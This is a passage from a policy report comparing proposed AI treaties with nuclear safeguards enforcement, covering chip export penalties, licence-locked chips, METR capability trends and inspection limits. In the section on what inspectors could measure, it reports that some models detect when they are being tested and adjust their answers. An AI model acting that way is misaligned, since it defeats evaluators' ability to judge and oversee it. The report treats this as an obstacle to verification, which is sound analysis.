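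The penalty works slowly, however, because the offender keeps the chips it already has. The United States would be very unlikely to cut off its own companies over a finding against itself, and any essential supplier could weaken the system by continuing to sell to the offender. Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency, at least at first, which would leave one of the two leading AI powers uninspected. The plan also depends on better AI continuing to require more computing power. If new methods allowed countries to train powerful models with fewer chips, or with ordinary ones, withholding the best chips would be a weaker penalty.

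American policy shows how much such a penalty depends on the exporter. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. In August 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. A threat to withhold chips over a safety breach is not very credible when the supplier sells exemptions.

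Market access could serve a similar purpose. Scholefield and colleagues describe a scheme by Robert Trager and others in which an international organisation would certify countries that enforce its standards. To stay certified, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. The review cites research that found treaties more effective when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement. This is encouraging, but trade treaties also reward members quickly, which a ban on training might not do. The scheme would work best against countries that need foreign customers. If the United States and China both stayed out, most of the products worth restricting would come from uncertified countries.

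A licence built into the chip would take effect faster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that can perform only a fixed amount of computation before they need a new licence. A national regulator or a treaty body would set the quotas and issue the licences. If it refused to renew one, the chip would stop or slow down sharply, even without an internet connection. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can activate later, so the basic method exists.

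In principle this solves the veto problem, because a deadlocked authority would issue no licences and the chips would stop working when their current licences expired. But Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest that renewals could be automatic in normal times, with refusals reserved for dangerous situations. The authority would then have to agree to refuse a renewal, and a member could block that decision to protect an ally. If national regulators issued the licences instead, each government would in effect be licensing itself.

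The technology also has gaps. The paper estimates that a version in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, could be ready within a year. But a well-equipped government might tamper with it or forge licences. Tamper-resistant hardware would take several years, and older chips would keep working without it. Gomes cites warnings that governments could use such controls to shut down activity they merely found inconvenient, and that even allies might avoid chips a foreign power could switch off.

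The table compares how the proposals would handle a serious breach.

| Proposal | Who decides, and how | How fast | Main penalty | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomes | An unnamed enforcement body; no voting rule | No deadline | Lost certification, then export controls | Any government that declines to act |
| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes, by expert judgement | During development, at intervals the institutes approve | A pause in the model's development | The government that has to order the pause |
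| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, by consensus | An answer in 5 days and access in 24 hours, but no deadline for the council | Surrender of hardware, calls for sanctions | Either of the two |
| If Anyone Builds It | Fifteen countries, by majority | The same | The same | Eight members together |
| Protective Actions, in both of these drafts | Any single party | At once in an emergency | Sabotage, seizure or military strikes | Nobody beforehand |
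| Belfield | An agency finds a breach and exporting countries respond | As the offender's chips go out of date | No new advanced chips | Any essential exporter |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A regulator or treaty body | When the current licence runs out | Chips stop or slow down | The licensing authority |

### What exists in late 2026

None of these systems is in operation. Papers by Belfield and by Scholefield and colleagues describe several arrangements that governments have made or agreed to make, including a network of AI safety institutes, a Council of Europe convention on AI and a UN scientific panel. These share test results, set out principles or assess evidence, but none can order a country to stop training a model. The closest thing to a working penalty is the US restriction on chip exports. The United States applies it to China because China is a rival, not because it has broken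 an agreed AI safety rule, so China cannot end the restriction by complying with such a rule.

Two initiatives in November 2026 showed that some governments want more. On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Independent oversight could eventually supply the inspectors, but Guterres cannot oblige any government to accept them. Member states would still need to decide who rules on a breach and what the consequences are.

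By 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. These alerts might help detect a problem, but the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so an inspector would have little basis for identifying a breach. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Either government could secretly train a model of any size without breaking a promise it made in Paris or to Guterres.

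## Which lessons of the nuclear record carry over to AI

No AI treaty is in force, so anyone designing one has to reason from other fields. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risks turn most often to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of those stress how much the two fields differ. Nuclear technology is physical and began under state control, while AI is largely software, comes from private companies and changes quickly. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it can also show which nuclear arrangements would fail for AI.

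Nuclear governance has happened only once. Nobody can observe how the same governments would have behaved without the Agency, or with a Council that had no veto, and only eight states have come before the Board. The record can show that a step in the procedure may fail, and often why, but not how likely the same step is to fail for AI. Looking at other international agreements helps a little. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the IAEA with four other arrangements: the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which exporters coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods.

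### Who would be accused

None of the six states that the Board has reported to the Council was a permanent member. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which are both permanent members. The nuclear record does not directly show what happens when a permanent member is accused of a breach, because the five permanent members accept safeguards only on facilities they choose to offer.

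The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer to a test, since it binds the permanent members of the Security Council as fully as its other members. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes two cases. In 2021 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, suspended some of Syria's privileges for violating it, while Russia protected Syria from harsher measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council and came under American sanctions, but the OPCW opened no official investigation, so Russia faced less scrutiny than Syria despite having the same legal duties.

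Defenders of an AI agreement can answer that the United States and China would not need the Council to punish them. Under the START treaties, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile sites, and a joint commission settled disputes by consensus. If one side broke the rules, the other's main penalty was to stop complying too. This worked for years, and the two governments resolved their disputes over the first treaty through diplomacy and the commission. The arrangement broke down over a quarrel that had little to do with the missiles it covered. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments promised to keep to the limits on warheads, but they could no longer inspect each other's sites.

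Shared interests might sustain such a bargain. The AI policy researcher Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that people generally do not want AI to escape human control or to make biological weapons easier to build. Governments could therefore agree on minimum safety standards and have inspectors audit everyone with very large amounts of computing power. Each government would then know that its rivals were taking basic precautions, which would ease the pressure to abandon its own. Brundage concedes that such rules might cover only the most extreme risks, and that inspectors could not decide what to do about a government that refused to follow the rules.

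One of the works that Hatz reviewed contrasts the NPT with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. If one country has a clear lead in AI when negotiations begin, its rival is likely to see a freeze as an attempt to preserve that lead.

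The nuclear and chemical cases strongly support the conclusion that the Security Council cannot serve as the final enforcer against the United States or China. The IAEA's cases provide no evidence on whether those two countries would keep an agreement that only they enforced, and START is a mixed precedent.

### Months of delay and the pace of AI

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks their progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

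At that rate, a delay of *t* months multiplies the horizon by 2 to the power of *t*/3.6. The table shows this multiplier for several intervals from the nuclear cases and, for contrast, for the inspection deadline in MIRI's draft treaty.

| Interval | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft: from complaint to entry, if its council approves at once | 6 days | 0.05 | 4 per cent |
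| North Korea, 1993: evidence shown to the Board to its report | 5 weeks | 0.3 | About a quarter |
| Iran, 2005–06: finding to report | 4.4 months | 1.2 | 2.3 times |
| Iran, 2006: report to sanctions | 10½ months | 2.9 | 7.5 times |
| Iran, 2025–26: finding to report | 15 months | 4.2 | 18 times |
| Syria, 2008–11: disclosure to finding | 37 months | 10 | About 1,200 times |

The figures in the last column mean less for longer intervals, because nobody knows whether the trend will continue. The thirteen and a half years between the first report on North Korea and the first sanctions would come to 45 doublings, but that number is not a forecast.

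The number of doublings over fifteen months is fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A 10 per cent change would mean between 3.8 and 4.6 doublings over the fifteen months, or growth of 14 to 25 times. The horizons are less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested and could change the doubling time.

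Doublings can also represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty does rise almost steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the doublings of 2025 and 2026 are roughly comparable with each other, though not with earlier ones.

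More important, the time horizon measures the best models in general, while an offender's progress during a delay would depend on its own chips and staff. The nuclear cases suggest that delay does most harm when the disputed work continues. Iran had largely suspended enrichment while the Board held back after 2003, but it later kept adding centrifuges while the Council passed several resolutions.

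Negotiators of the 2015 deal wanted to keep Iran about a year away from enough uranium for a bomb, to leave time for diplomacy if Iran broke the rules. Brundage warns that the equivalent "breakout time" for AI might be hours, minutes or even seconds for some specific but important changes, although it might also be months for the most dangerous activities. If the shorter times are right, even a six-day inspection would come too late.

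The nuclear record strongly supports the claim that governments take months or years to act when they hope to negotiate or when the accused has powerful friends. It cannot show how much danger AI would add during such a delay. An AI treaty would depend less on a quick verdict if it required suspected work to stop while the case was open.

### What inspectors could measure

Critics of the analogy are most persuasive on evidence. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that a government cannot build a nuclear weapon without particular materials, which leave traces that inspectors can detect in tiny amounts. AI is general-purpose software, which they consider difficult or impossible to contain, especially as developers release more of it openly. They prefer oversight modelled on the approval of medicines, with an international body like the UN's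 climate panel to assess evidence. They still credit the IAEA with helping to reverse the breaches it found in every country except North Korea. That was generous, because Syria was still obstructing the Agency's inspectors in 2023.

Sampling for physical traces works once inspectors are in the right building, but they have usually needed intelligence, informants or a confession to find it. Dust from an Iranian workshop exposed undeclared enrichment in 2003, but only after an opposition group had drawn attention to the programme. In Syria, about 73 tonnes of uranium metal stayed hidden for years after inspectors began asking questions.

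Inspectors could count a site's AI chips to estimate the most training it could do. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the level above which MIRI's draft would ban training, would then take about 29,000 chip-days. A site with 1,000 chips would need 29 days, and one with 16 chips would need about five years. Small clusters therefore matter little unless someone links many of them. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would finish in three days, before inspectors could enter under the draft's six-day timetable. Inspectors might still find the chips after the model had been moved elsewhere.

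Counting chips does not show how they have been used, because the same hardware can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Centrifuges can likewise make reactor fuel or bomb material, but the enriched uranium shows how far the enrichment went. Hidden chips are also harder to detect than hidden nuclear material because they do not give off radiation.

The comparison no longer holds once a model exists. Nuclear accounting relies on the fact that a kilogram of uranium that arrives in one place must have left another. A trained model is a file that can be copied without changing the original, so an inventory would show no loss. Hatz notes that the release of trained models has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls that rely on hardware.

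Testing a model's abilities is harder still. Rost (2026) rates the IAEA "strong" on accountability in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* because its inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they cannot prove that it lacks one. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, with up to 80 per cent accuracy, and adjust their answers. Inspectors may need to be as capable as a model to judge it, a problem they do not face with centrifuges. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgement, but the difficulty of proving that a model lacks an ability does not depend on them.

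The safeguards rule for reporting a state would cause problems if copied into an AI treaty. The IAEA Board may report a state when the Agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. This low burden of proof works because a cooperative state can usually satisfy the inspectors about its declared material. If an AI treaty let its board report any country whose models inspectors could not show to be harmless, the board could report every country with an advanced model, and would then choose among them on political grounds.

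Defenders have practical answers. Brundage thinks the supply of AI chips is easier to monitor than that of nuclear technology. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the advanced chips, and another, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. By contrast, nine countries have nuclear weapons. Tracking the ten largest data centres, each of which costs billions of dollars, might be quite feasible. Tracking the largest hundred would be much harder, and so would checking whether a company had switched off a safety feature that slowed its research.

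*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec 2026) examines 24 of the Agency's tools and looks for AI equivalents. The easiest to copy is a database of public information. The Agency's version automatically collects news, company announcements, journal articles and social media posts. It refreshes twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Researchers could build one for AI without any government's consent. The Egyptian case shows the value of public information, because Agency staff learned of Egypt's undeclared work from scientific publications.

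Krawec considers voluntary reporting by AI companies moderately feasible, since they already publish some test results. An itemised list of the chips, processors, memory and cooling equipment at each data centre is the tool closest to nuclear accounting, but it scores low on feasibility because no international body has the power to demand it. These ratings measure how easily people could set up the tools, and are little guide to how well the tools would catch a government that was hiding something.

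The nuclear record strongly supports giving inspectors access to undeclared sites and several independent sources of information. It is weaker evidence that inspectors could measure compute as reliably as uranium, and no evidence that they could certify a model as safe.

### Whether a clear definition would prevent delay

No legal text defines non-compliance with nuclear safeguards, and governments used this gap to postpone a finding on Iran and avoid one on South Korea. Draft AI rules that limit the number of operations in a training run seem to have solved this problem, because a run either exceeds 10²⁴ operations or it does not.

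Parties can still dispute how a numerical limit applies, however. Iran argued that its 1991 uranium imports fell below the reporting threshold. An AI company could similarly question whether further training of an existing model counts towards a training limit, or whether two runs at separate sites count as one. Drafters can answer the questions they foresee, but developers will keep finding new ways to divide the work.

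A strict numerical threshold can also exclude a case that deserves attention. The first gap inspectors found in North Korea's accounts was below the Agency's threshold for a discrepancy. A rule that treated every gap below that threshold as compliant would have stopped staff from pursuing this one.

Limits on training also need revision as methods improve, because developers learn to get the same performance from fewer operations. A limit that isn't tightened would gradually permit more dangerous models, even if everyone obeyed it. If every member must agree to a revision, any one of them can block it. Wasil and colleagues report that critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists of controlled goods in this way.

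Agreement on the danger may matter more than precise treaty wording. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, it was clear that nuclear weapons could destroy cities. Afina and Lewis wrote in June 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI, and Wasil, who favours an agreement, accepted in 2024 that experts still disagreed about whether and when such threats would arise. A government that doubts the danger has less reason to treat a breach as urgent, however clearly a treaty defines it.

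The nuclear record gives weak support for the idea that a clear definition of non-compliance prevents delay. Vagueness made delay easier in 2003 and 2004, but the longest wait between a finding and a report came after the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025. The sponsoring governments waited because they hoped for a negotiated solution, and no definition would have removed that motive. A deadline for the report might have shortened the wait, but it would also have given the Board more reason to put off the finding.

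### Chip supply, companies and the right to leave

The Iranian case and studies of American sanctions threats both suggest that penalties hurt most when the offender depends on those who impose them. This is one of the better-supported lessons of the nuclear record, and it is relevant to AI because advanced chips have only a few essential suppliers.

Withholding chips as a penalty would work best against countries that need to import them, and least against the United States, which would be unlikely to cut off its own companies. China has reason to build its own supply with or without a treaty, because the United States already restricts its purchases. Each time an exporter withholds chips as a penalty, it gives other buyers a reason to look for alternatives.

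Companies also complicate the comparison, because they run the most advanced AI projects. In the nuclear cases they were mostly suppliers, like the German engineers who brought centrifuge designs to Iraq. The IAEA makes its agreements with governments, which answer for everything that happens on their territory, but a government may know less about an AI project than the company running it. South Korea told the Agency that its scientists had enriched uranium without the government's knowledge. A government whose AI company broke a training limit could make the same excuse, and it might well be true.

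Companies also have secrets to protect. Wasil and colleagues recall that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose proprietary information. The convention still has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme went undetected under it until defectors revealed it.

A recent case shows how far a company may open itself to outsiders. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR study internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made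 redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss.

Nuclear inspectors also keep what they learn confidential, but the Board can see it. In 1993 its members looked at satellite pictures of North Korea's waste site before they voted. The board of an AI agency would include governments whose own companies compete with the accused one. Its members might pass on any evidence they saw, but without seeing it they would have to vote on the inspectors' word. METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it harder to ask governments to rely on a summary. Anthropic agreed to the study voluntarily, and Rost observes that even Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models before release.

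There is little evidence on withdrawal because North Korea is the only state that has tried to leave the NPT. Rost rates the nuclear system "strained" on its ability to correct violations, partly because a member can leave on about three months' notice. At METR's rate, three months is a little less than one doubling. A country that left an AI treaty would keep its chips and trained models, much as North Korea kept its reactor and plutonium. But the chips would go out of date much sooner than plutonium does, so exporters would have some leverage over the country for a few years.

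States can also evade a treaty's obligations without formally withdrawing. Iran has stayed in the NPT while keeping inspectors away from the bombed sites, and Russia suspended its participation in New START without leaving the treaty. Drafters who concentrate on notice periods may be guarding against the less likely problem. Wasil adds that an AI agreement would not have to last forever, because its purpose would be to give researchers time to learn how to build advanced AI safely. Nobody knows how long that work would take, and politics and technical breakthroughs would determine whether researchers had 10, 30 or 50 years. The NPT has lasted more than 50 years with one disputed departure, which is encouraging, though most of its members never wanted nuclear weapons.

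### Whether strikes discourage inspection

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, one day after the Board's finding (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026). Iran suspended cooperation with the Agency later that month, citing safety concerns and the Agency's failure to condemn the attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). Bombing and demands for access continued a year later. On 10 June 2026, the Board called for "essential and urgent" access to Iran's sites, hours after American aircraft had struck the country (Liechtenstein, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026).

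The American ambassador to the Agency said in September that the report to the Council was necessary to send the message that "safeguards obligations are not optional", according to the Arms Control Association. Other governments could instead conclude from the same events that a state may admit inspectors for years, receive an unfavourable finding and be bombed the next day. Brundage thinks the attacks show the limits of inspection, since hardly anyone doubted the Agency's main conclusions about Iran and yet "bombs are still falling". The remaining disagreement was over whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors can't measure. Brundage thinks the 2015 deal might have prevented the crisis if it had still been in place.

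Older cases are mixed. Iraq turned to secret enrichment after the 1981 strike on its reactor, and the 1998 bombing began a long gap in inspections. But threats brought inspectors back to Iraq in 2002 and may have helped to reveal Syria's hidden uranium in 2026. A threat can persuade a government to admit inspectors if it expects that doing so will keep it safe, but that expectation is hard to restore after an attack.

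The claim that military strikes discourage countries from accepting inspection has weak support. It rests on a plausible motive and one clear case, Iran. Cause and effect are difficult to separate because the attackers chose countries that were already hiding work or restricting inspectors. Iran, for example, had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. There is no sign so far that the strikes have driven other countries away from inspection. The European Union's figures imply that 138 states had a Protocol in force for 2025, up from 137 the year before. But most of these states have nothing to hide, and the few governments that might one day want a weapon are unlikely to announce what they have concluded from the strikes.

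The same problem could arise for AI as soon as countries declared their data centres, because a list of sites would help an attacker, as a list of Iran's uranium stores would have. Large data centres are harder to hide than drums of uranium, so a declaration would reveal less. But if a treaty also allowed members to attack each other's data centres, as MIRI's draft does, governments would have to identify the sites and then trust their rivals' judgement about when to strike.

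Some strategists regard that exposure as useful. Hatz describes a proposal called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which adapts the Cold War idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. If every major power could sabotage the others' AI projects, none would race for dominance. The theory works only if each side knows roughly what the others are building, so inspection might strengthen it. Nuclear enforcement does not test this theory, because Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.
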